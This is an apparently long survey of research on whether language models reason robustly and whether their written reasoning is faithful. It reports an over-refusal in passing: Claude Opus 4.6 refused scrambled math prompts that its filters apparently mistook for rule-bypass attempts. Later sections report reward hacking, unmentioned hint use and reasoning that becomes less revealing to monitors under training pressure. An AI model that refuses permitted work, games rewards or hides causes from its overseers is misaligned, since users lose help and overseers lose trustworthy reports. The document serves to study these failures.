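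Part of this drop comes from inconsistency between runs rather than from the wording. A model that gets a prompt right in five of six runs has a one in three chance of being right in all four runs drawn at random from those six. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to this inconsistency and half to prompts that a model failed every time.

### Accuracy, Stability and Collapse Point

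In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) creates variants of 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of severity. Six of the seven families of variants keep the original answer but reword the problem, change its formatting, or add typing errors, irrelevant sentences, padding or conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the correct response is to point this out.

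Let cᵢ be the score for the answer to variant i, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with partial credit possible on unanswerable questions. Let mᵢ be how much of the text has changed:

mᵢ = 1 − 2M / T

Here M is the number of matching characters, and T is the total number of characters in the original and the variant together. The three measures, for a set of n variants, are:

Accuracy = Σ cᵢ / n

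Stability = Σ (cᵢ × mᵢ) / Σ mᵢ

Collapse Point = the lowest level at which Accuracy is below 80% of the model's Accuracy on the original problems

Suppose three variants have m values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A model that misses only the last has an Accuracy of 67% and a Stability of 30%. If it misses only the first, its Accuracy is still 67% but its Stability is 90%.

Suppose a model gets 90% of the original problems right, which puts its Collapse Point threshold at 72%. If it scores 88%, 85%, 74%, 70% and 66% at the five levels, its Collapse Point is level 4. A model that never drops below its threshold has no Collapse Point. Because the threshold depends on the model's own starting score, a low starting score doesn't by itself lead to an early Collapse Point.

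The formula measures accuracy, with more weight on variants whose text has changed more. "Stability" is a slightly misleading name for this, since the formula doesn't compare a model's answers with one another. The variants with more weight also aren't always harder. Adding a 100-character sentence about the weather to a 100-character problem gives an m of 0.33, while changing "3 seconds" to "2 seconds" would give 0.01, even though only the second edit affects the answer.

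The measures also mostly test whether a model keeps its answer when it should. The memorising program would get perfect Accuracy and Stability on the six families that keep the answer. It would fail the unanswerable questions, but no variant has a new numerical answer. The five levels of unanswerable questions differ in type, from missing information to impossible premises, so a Collapse Point there doesn't show how much stress a model can take.

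### Objections to perturbation tests

One objection is that irrelevant details distract people too. Kelly and colleagues had people answer one prompt from each group of four, and individuals were right 90.8% of the time. If they did equally well on all four prompts and their errors were independent, they would get a whole group right about 68% of the time. The best models beat that estimate on a stricter test, but people were not tested on whole groups.

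So failing some variants doesn't show that a model can't reason, unless it shows the same about people. But it does show that the model's answers depend on things they shouldn't, which matters to anyone relying on those answers. People may also be bad at anticipating these failures. Kelly and colleagues found that the categories of problem people found harder tended to be easier for models (correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while models struggled to count objects in pictures.

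Another objection is that adding a sentence invites the reader to treat it as relevant. Suppose a shop sells 12 lamps on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, and three of the lamps it sold on Tuesday were blue. How many lamps did it sell in total? People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader might look for a use for the three blue lamps. But subtracting them to get 18 is wrong on any sensible reading, because the shop sold them too.

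The objection is more convincing when a model may have misjudged what the examiner wanted. Yang and Wang asked models to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies, but in 11 of those they pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version. Yang and Wang later retested four models with the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and asked them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer valid ones. Such a test therefore partly measures how a model interprets the task. Examiners can reduce this problem by trying several sets of instructions, or by making changes that give no hint, such as new names.

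Whoever designs a perturbation test also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Defenders of safety have similar trouble saying which situations count as nearby. Timothy Williamson accepts that we may have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe. Perturbation tests would be circular in the same way if "irrelevant" just meant "what a good reasoner would ignore".

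In mathematics and engineering, examiners can avoid this circle by working out the answer to each variant independently. Yang and Wang used two separate methods for each problem and required the answers to agree to one part in a million. Checking variants of everyday questions is harder. Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 of the 251 groups that had passed their human test, for reasons such as ambiguity, wrong answer keys and variants that had changed the task. Golsefid's checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidate variants, but they relied partly on language models, and people haven't yet validated a sample of those judgements.

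Even with perfect answer keys, people testing a model for robustness have to choose which changes to include. Vandenburgh argues that a model needs to withstand the changes people expect to meet in use, not every change an adversary could devise. Human judgement would fail the stricter test too, since a mule painted to look like a zebra could fool people. Vandenburgh's standard seems right for a hospital that controls its own scanners, but it is less reassuring for a public chatbot, whose users can type anything.

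Finally, a large enough set of shortcuts could pass any finite test, since a table of the test's answers would pass it. Examiners can make this much harder by using variants that the model's developers have never seen, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private for this reason. If a model gets all of 300 randomly chosen new variants right, an examiner can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of variants from the same source.

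That figure doesn't cover other kinds of change. Even if Hans had correctly answered 300 sums posed by people who knew the answers, no one could have inferred from that how he would do with someone who didn't.

A set of shortcuts that worked for every possible variant would be robust reasoning. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant number that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. The program uses y in its calculation, but its answer is always right, so its reasoning is robust even though the method is odd. Anyone who still thinks that something is missing must have a property other than robustness in mind.

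## What happens to models' answers when the problem is changed

Researchers have run many perturbation tests on language models, and the results depend on both the model and the change. Stronger models answer correctly despite many changes that cause weaker ones to fail, but irrelevant information still misleads some of the strongest.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple ran an influential early test, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the results. Changing the names tests invariance, since the answer stays the same, while changing the numbers tests responsiveness, since the answer usually changes. The models had more trouble with new numbers than with new names. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on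 the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because they had seen the originals in training. For GPT-4o, the difference was negligible.

Scores also varied from one set of new versions to another. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. It must have solved some problems in only some of their versions, since otherwise its score would have been the same on every set. But a gap of this size isn't surprising. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its best and worst scores over 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

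The best-known result came from adding one irrelevant clause to a math problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced the accuracy of every model tested. The largest drop, over 65%, was for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

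### An economics exam with red herrings

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested how irrelevant passages affect newer models on much harder problems. The paper's exam has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them.

Each problem has a second version with a red herring, a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Akimitsu posed both versions with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation." All four forms use the same problems, so differences between them can't come from one group of problems being harder. Thirty-eight models answered each form five times, which produced 45,402 scored replies.

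All the models ran in their default mode. By default, 17 of them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote out separate reasoning before answering. Another 16, including GPT-5.4 and every Claude model in the exam, up to Opus 4.7, can do this but didn't by default. The other five have no reasoning mode. The results therefore don't show how the Claude models or GPT-5.4 would have done with reasoning switched on.

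The models got 58.7% of the clean problems right, and adding the red herring lowered this by 12.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 points, while the worst-affected model lost 27.3. More accurate models didn't lose fewer points on average, though Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate, was among the least affected.

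| Type of model | Right, clean problems | Right, with red herring | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection", because the number of points lost did not differ significantly among the three groups. But the last column, calculated from the same figures, shows that models with no reasoning mode lost nearly twice as large a share of their right answers as models that reason by default. Both comparisons are between different models, so neither shows the effect of turning on reasoning in the same model.

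When models were asked to explain their answers, the red herring lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1% and the share of replies with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share of replies whose answer followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the explanation would have missed most of the decline. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points overall, but it didn't reduce the loss from the red herring.

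Repeating the question wouldn't reliably expose the mistake either. When the red herring was present, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often, but models with no reasoning mode became slightly more likely to give the same answer every time, even though they got more answers wrong.

The loss of accuracy is well established for these problems. The main judge was another model, Grok 4.3, and a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of final answers in a sample. A fixed rule could mark 7,434 of the replies without a judge, and on those the loss was larger, at 21 points. The marks for reasoning are less reliable, because Grok had the right answer in its prompt when it assessed the steps and may have marked them more harshly when the final answer was wrong.

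Akimitsu also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with red herrings as 0.18 points *easier* on average. This small difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and rating a problem as easier isn't the same as being more confident in an answer, so "More Confident" in the title is an overstatement.

The red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that models had rated as easy in their clean form. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter they rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model already gets wrong every time. In the hardest-rated quarter, models had failed every attempt at the clean problem in 42% of cases, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu kept only the problems that a model usually solved,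 the trend was about half as strong.

No version of a problem contains a harmless passage as long as the misleading one, so some of the 12-point loss might come from the extra text and not from what it says.

### Where a distraction takes effect inside a model

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) added distracting clauses to school problems. As a control, they matched each one with a harmless clause of the same length that contained the same numbers. They then looked for the source of the errors inside Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers.

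They first studied how the model solves ordinary problems. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Qu and Gomes argue that the model works through such a problem in four stages:

1. By layer 22, it has stripped away details of the story such as "Janet" and "ducks".
2. By layer 36, it has planned the operations, which here means subtracting two amounts and multiplying by a price.
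3. At layer 40, it puts the numbers into the plan.
4. By layer 80, it has computed the answer, $18.

Some of these stages can be detected directly in the activations. A simple classifier could detect names from the story with 78% accuracy before layer 22, but only 53% at that layer, which is close to chance. The planning stage was harder to detect because the same calculation can follow many equivalent plans, so Qu and Gomes instead used *activation patching*, copying activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes.

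They applied this to 346 pairs in which the model solved the problem with the harmless clause but not the one with the distracting clause. At each layer, they corrected the model's representation of the distracting problem by replacing the activations for its text with those from the harmless version. On a scale from 0 (no effect on the answer) to 1 (full effect), the replacement scored 1.00 up to layer 22 but only 0.10 by layer 36. The distracting clause therefore caused the error while the model was planning which operations to use.

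Each layer divides attention among many parallel units called heads. Qu and Gomes found 134 heads in the planning layers that drew on the distracting clause and pushed the model against using it. Doubling the output of these heads fixed 51% of the model's failures, while doubling about as many random heads from other layers fixed 19%. Some failures were therefore fragile enough for an arbitrary disturbance to fix them.

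Another 163 heads pushed the model towards using the distracting clause. Switching off both groups on problems that the model normally solved cut its accuracy from 100% to 2%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 98%. Two people read samples of the failures without knowing which heads were off. With the planning heads off, 91% of the failures involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% with the randomly chosen heads off.

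Doubling the heads that pushed towards the distraction also fixed 33% of failures, so the two groups don't simply have opposite effects. Most of the evidence comes from one older model solving school mathematics, but it still weakens the inference that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew from similar errors. Llama seems to have a reusable procedure for solving word problems, with a planning step that irrelevant information can disrupt. Its reasoning is not robust, but that doesn't mean it has only memorised patterns.

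### Scrambled competition problems

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* tests much stranger changes. It transforms problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways, all of which keep the mathematics and the answer the same. Some reverse the order of the words, some write the text back and forth across a grid, and others interleave the problem with a second one. In nearly every case, the prompt includes instructions for recovering the original.

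GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost far more, including Nemotron-7B (53%) and Qwen3-30B (47%).

Claude Opus 4.6 is an outlier among the leading models, with an average loss of 52%, because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The researchers hypothesize that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass its rules. For a user who needs an answer, a refusal is no better than a wrong answer, but the 52% loss is very weak evidence of how well Claude would reason about the problems it declined.

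The open-weight results also need careful interpretation. A model must unscramble the text before it can solve the problem, so a score of zero doesn't show that it couldn't do the mathematics. Models process text as tokens, which makes changes that break words into separate letters especially awkward for them. Qwen3 scored 0% when the benchmark interleaved two problems letter by letter, but all the models coped fairly well with changes to whole words, such as inserting "not not". Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked horizontally through a grid, but 65% when it snaked vertically. Replies that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong, and Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one type of grid problem and got none right.

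So that models wouldn't have to unscramble anything, the researchers asked them to solve several ordinary, unrelated problems in one reply, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on the final problem than when they solved it alone, while the leading proprietary models held up better. The researchers measured attention in three of the open-weight models and found that 10% to 16.5% of it in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. This may explain the decline, but unlike Qu and Gomes, the researchers didn't alter the attention to see whether accuracy recovered.

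### Conflicting instructions and impossible premises

Golsefid tested four older or smaller models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini) on problems altered with increasing severity. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never reached a Collapse Point when the problems contained new wording, typing errors, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences. All four models collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at the most severe level, where the added text was made to look like a command from an administrator.

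How often the models flagged an unanswerable question depended greatly on why it had no answer. They flagged 92% to 95% of problems with missing information, but the three larger models flagged only 7% to 8% of problems with an impossible premise. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number, although the prompt told them not to invent an answer to an impossible scenario. Phi-4-mini flagged 47% of these problems, despite being the weakest of the four at ordinary ones. Being good at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will check whether a question makes sense.

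GPT-4o mini judged these replies and was also one of the models tested, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. Three newer models did much better on a related task, Yang and Wang's engineering test, where they rejected nearly all the impossible problems or at least pointed out the flaw. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the near-total failure in Golsefid's study is clearly not typical of all current models.

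### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most contested results concern problems that get longer while the method for solving them stays the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

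The team, also at Apple, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1, and o3-mini at two settings. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on large enough puzzles. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy fell to nearly zero, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

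*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) rejects the conclusion that these failures reveal a fundamental limit on reasoning. It objects that replies were limited in length, that some puzzles had no solution, and that solution length was used to measure difficulty. Its acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The point about solution length is sound because small slips add up. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, it will complete a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time. So the share of puzzles solved can fall steeply without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. Slips would also explain why giving models the algorithm didn't help, since a model could know what to do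 and still make mistakes. But a model that makes such slips still isn't applying the method reliably.

Length limits are a less convincing explanation for the first failures. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. At that rate, a complete solution wouldn't exceed the limit until 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models mostly stopped well short of the limit.

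Claude also did badly on a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be left with someone else's agent unless their own is there. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, but Claude failed to solve it. On this type of puzzle, its moves were valid only up to about the fourth, whereas it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Neither slips nor length limits can easily explain these results. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain fewer examples of the river puzzle. If so, Claude's success depended partly on familiarity, which is better evidence that it lacks a general problem-solving method than its collapse on long puzzles.

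Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained older models, since replaced, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. The article includes no test results to support this. If he is right about the quirk, Apple's experiments still described the older models correctly, and the mistake was to draw conclusions about reasoning models in general.

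Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the same results instead exposed a limit on how far a model can follow the kinds of steps it learned in training. He thinks newer models have pushed this limit back unevenly without removing it. If he is right, GPT-5.5 should also collapse on longer or unfamiliar puzzles, whereas on Bubeck's view it should keep succeeding as long as it has room to write the solution. Researchers could test these predictions by giving newer models both larger versions of Apple's puzzles and new puzzles with short solutions.

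### How far the results apply to newer models

GPT-5.5 took Akimitsu's economics exam with its reasoning on, and the red herrings lowered its accuracy too. This doesn't refute Bubeck's claim, which was about Apple's results. But it shows that GPT-5.5's reasoning isn't robust to every irrelevant change, regardless of how it performs on the Tower of Hanoi.

Results for the same model also depend on how researchers run it. GPT-5.4 lost just 3% on the scrambled competition problems at its highest reasoning setting, but it took the economics exam without separate reasoning. These two studies therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 handles scrambled text better than red herrings, or whether it did better on the scrambled problems because of the reasoning.

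A small average drop in accuracy can also hide large drops on particular problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give examples from olympiad-level mathematics. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% when they rephrased it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% when they added typing errors. They chose these examples to show that their changes could disrupt strong models, so the figures don't measure how common such failures are. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be chance.

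None of the experiments in this section tested a model released after August 2026, so they can't show how robust the latest models are. The models that lost many points on scrambled text and almost never noticed impossible premises were weaker ones, and stronger models have already done much better on the same or similar tests. The losses from plausible but irrelevant information are more likely to persist, because they affected nearly every model in Akimitsu's exam, and the more accurate models lost no fewer points than the others.

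Štefánik and colleagues designed a competition to find out whether researchers can predict these failures without running the changed problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and predict, from evidence such as its activations, whether the model will still answer correctly after a given type of change. In early trials on one small model, a classifier that used the activations was right 58% of the time, and one that used signals of the model's confidence while it wrote its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

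## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

The obvious way to learn how a model got an answer is to read its written reasoning. Whether this works depends on three separate things: whether the reasoning is logically valid, whether it caused the answer, and whether it mentions everything else that helped cause the answer.

Suppose someone asks a model how many posts there are along a straight 30-metre fence, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. The right answer is 7. Here are three ways a model could get it. In the first two, the file with the question also contains a stray note reading "7".

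| Written reasoning | How the model got 7 | Valid? | Caused the answer? | Mentions every cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 ÷ 5 = 6 gaps, and 6 + 1 = 7 posts" | It copied the note | yes | no | no |
| "30 ÷ 5 = 6 gaps, and 6 + 1 = 7 posts" | It calculated from its text, but added the 1 only because of the note | yes | yes | no |
| "30 ÷ 5 = 5 gaps, and 5 + 2 = 7 posts" | It calculated from its text, with no note in the file | no | yes | yes |

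The first two texts are identical, so nobody could tell those two cases apart by reading them. The third contains two mistakes that cancel out, yet it accurately shows how the model got its answer.

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the answer. Only the third text is faithful by that definition, and it is also the only invalid one. No text could list every number inside the network, so researchers test for completeness by introducing something that they can show changed the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it.

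### Right answers from invalid steps

Reasoning in ordinary English is hard to check for validity because it digresses and its sentences can be ambiguous. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* explored it, and a path to the goal. The models learned to write a search record followed by a path. A program then replayed each record and rejected it if, for example, the search went through a wall or led to a different path than the model gave.

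A model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a valid record of the search. Correct solutions had valid records less often on harder mazes. A model with less training data solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and 51.8% of those solutions had valid records. The standard for validity is strict, since one bad move invalidates a record thousands of tokens long.

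The team then trained the models further with the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarding results but not reasoning. For a model that had learned on mazes with randomly scattered walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. So the share of all mazes where it gave a right path with an invalid record rose from about 11% to about 50%. Rewarding right answers doesn't always damage the reasoning, though. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, about 98% of solutions still had valid records.

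### Replacing the reasoning with something irrelevant

Valmeekam and colleagues also shuffled the records in the training data, so that each maze came with a search through a different maze. On the loop-free mazes, a model trained with swapped records solved 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with correct records and 10.0% for one trained with no records. On mazes with open, cave-like spaces, another model trained with swapped records solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for its counterpart with correct ones. If the models had been learning to search from the search records, the shuffling should have ruined them.

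In a smaller experiment that varied the share of records swapped, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the share approached 100%. The researchers infer that the records helped by being consistent, whether or not they were relevant.

They swapped the records during training and did not change a finished model's reasoning. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without learning to write anything relevant about them, but not that a model ignores relevant reasoning when it does write it.

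In an earlier experiment from 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman at New York University showed that a string of dots could replace written reasoning on certain problems, but they had to train models specially to use the dots. Quanta Magazine cites the result as a reason to doubt that the words matter.

Each dot gives the network another forward pass, but dots can't carry a result from one pass to the next. Attention passes information only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of dependent steps still has to fit within the network's layers. With real text, a model can write "6 gaps" at the end of one pass and start from that result at the bottom layer of the next. Dots are therefore most useful for work that splits into many small parts that the network can do in parallel.

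### Corrupting one step at a time

To find out whether a model uses the reasoning it writes, researchers can change a step and see whether the answer moves. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step, then added the words "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately. They measured P, the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning:

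necessity = |P with the step intact − P with the step altered|, earlier steps intact

sufficiency = |P with the step intact − P with the step altered|, earlier steps also altered

True-Thinking Score = (necessity + sufficiency) / 2

Suppose altering a step lowers P from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are altered too. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. The model hardly needs this step when the earlier steps are intact but can rely on it when they are altered, which a test of necessity alone would have missed.

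Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. A revised version of their paper reports that on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps mattered a great deal. On AIME problems, 2.3% of the steps written by a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored above 0.7.

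The score probably overstates how much of the text is useless, because the method prompts the model for the answer right after each step. Early in a solution, the model may not yet be able to answer, so P is close to zero whether or not the step is intact, and the step scores low even if everything later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tended to score higher, and they acknowledge that their method can miss some causal pathways.

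They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that Nemotron's accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that the scores are meaningful, but it only partly answers the objection. If a model writes "30 ÷ 5 = 6" and later "6 + 1 = 7", it can still get 7 from the second step after the first is deleted, even though it may have needed the first step to write the second.

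A model can also write a step that checks its own work and then not use it. Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where earlier steps contained errors and the model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. They then moved the activations for the check in the direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At best, this made the model give the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The wording of the check stayed the same, so whether a model uses a step depends on more than its wording.

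### Inserting an arithmetic error

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. Each model attempted 100 problems twice, once with correct steps and once with steps that contained an arithmetic error.

| Model | Right, given correct steps | Right, given an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
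| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96% | 78% |

The average drop was 18 percentage points, but only 7 for GPT-5.2, which Aravindan and Kejriwal don't mark as statistically significant.

In one problem, a boy starts with 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. The supplied steps gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The text therefore affected the answer through its meaning, which a string of dots seems unable to do.

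A small drop is harder to interpret, because a model might ignore the text or might read it closely enough to catch the error. On another problem, the supplied steps gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated it as 33 and flagged the "typo". Mistral Large wrote that it would review the steps and correct any mistakes, then used 33 without identifying the error. Both models had clearly read the text, so their correct answers don't show that the steps had no effect.

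The researchers also wrote the faulty steps, and a model may be more or less likely to rely on someone else's partial solution than on its own.

They also removed some of the steps and prompted the model with "Therefore, the answer is:". Accuracy fell by only 2 points on average, but by 15 for Ministral 3B. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote out the missing steps before answering, so the deletion didn't force them to answer without the reasoning.

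### Planting a hint

None of these tests can detect a cause that the model leaves out of its reasoning. To look for omissions, researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the model's written reasoning should mention the hint. They adjusted their figures for switches that would have happened by chance.

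*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so in its written reasoning 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that presented the answer as improperly obtained, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models mentioned the hints they used less often on the harder of two question sets.

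The Anthropic team also trained a model on tasks it could *reward hack*, meaning it could earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The model learned to hack almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the hack in fewer than 2% of its replies.

These tests don't show whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer. A model might use a hint to choose between two options and then rely on its written reasoning to confirm the choice, like the model that accounted for the extra fence post because of the note. But someone reading the reasoning to check whether something improper influenced the answer would have been misled most of the time.

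### An accidental penalty at Google

Training can also make a model more secretive. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model's training, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

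During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the words would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model probably still mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer words.

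For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, and the model kept writing about hacks at roughly the same rate. This supports the view that the penalty on the text caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the evidence is only one pair of small runs.

At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly 89% of its hacks, far more than the models in Anthropic's tests. Some of the difference may be due to the tasks, since picking a hinted option takes no planning, but a model may have to work out in writing how to trick a more complicated grading system. The two companies also identified hacks differently, so the figures don't show that models have become more honest since 2025.

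### A stable answer with an unstable rationale

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, a harmless change to the question should leave both intact or upset both. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions with a method called MATCHA. It inserts stray tokens into a question, then replaces them with tokens chosen to disturb the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. It finds these replacements using the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each token. A second model checks that the question still means the same thing.

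In one example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. The altered question included the meaningless string "amps-bal". DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small version of R1, gave the right answer, 16. It then treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons, got a total of 18, and detected that this didn't match its earlier answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using questions that each model had originally answered correctly. Inserting tokens into the questions produced a right answer with a wrong rationale in 4% to 14% of cases, depending on the model. A second method, which slightly changed the numbers representing the question instead of its wording, did so in 6% to 15%. The inserted tokens also made 30% to 50% of the answers wrong, so the answers weren't especially robust either. Of the answers that stayed right, 6% to 23% had a wrong rationale.

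On multi-step school problems, the careful search for damaging tokens produced this mismatch in 14.7% of cases for Llama-3-8B, but inserting tokens at random already produced it in 10.0%.

MATCHA makes the model answer first and reason afterwards, so the rationale cannot have caused the answer. It therefore tests explanations given after the fact, and its results don't transfer directly to models that reason first. But it also shows how much the models it tested lose by answering first. They got 71% to 85% of single-step problems right, but only 10% to 25% of multi-step ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of these models, got 96% on problems from the same multi-step set when Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it the first steps and let it write the rest. That help makes the comparison unfair, but the gap is too wide for the written steps to have had no effect on the answers.

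### Thought or mumbling

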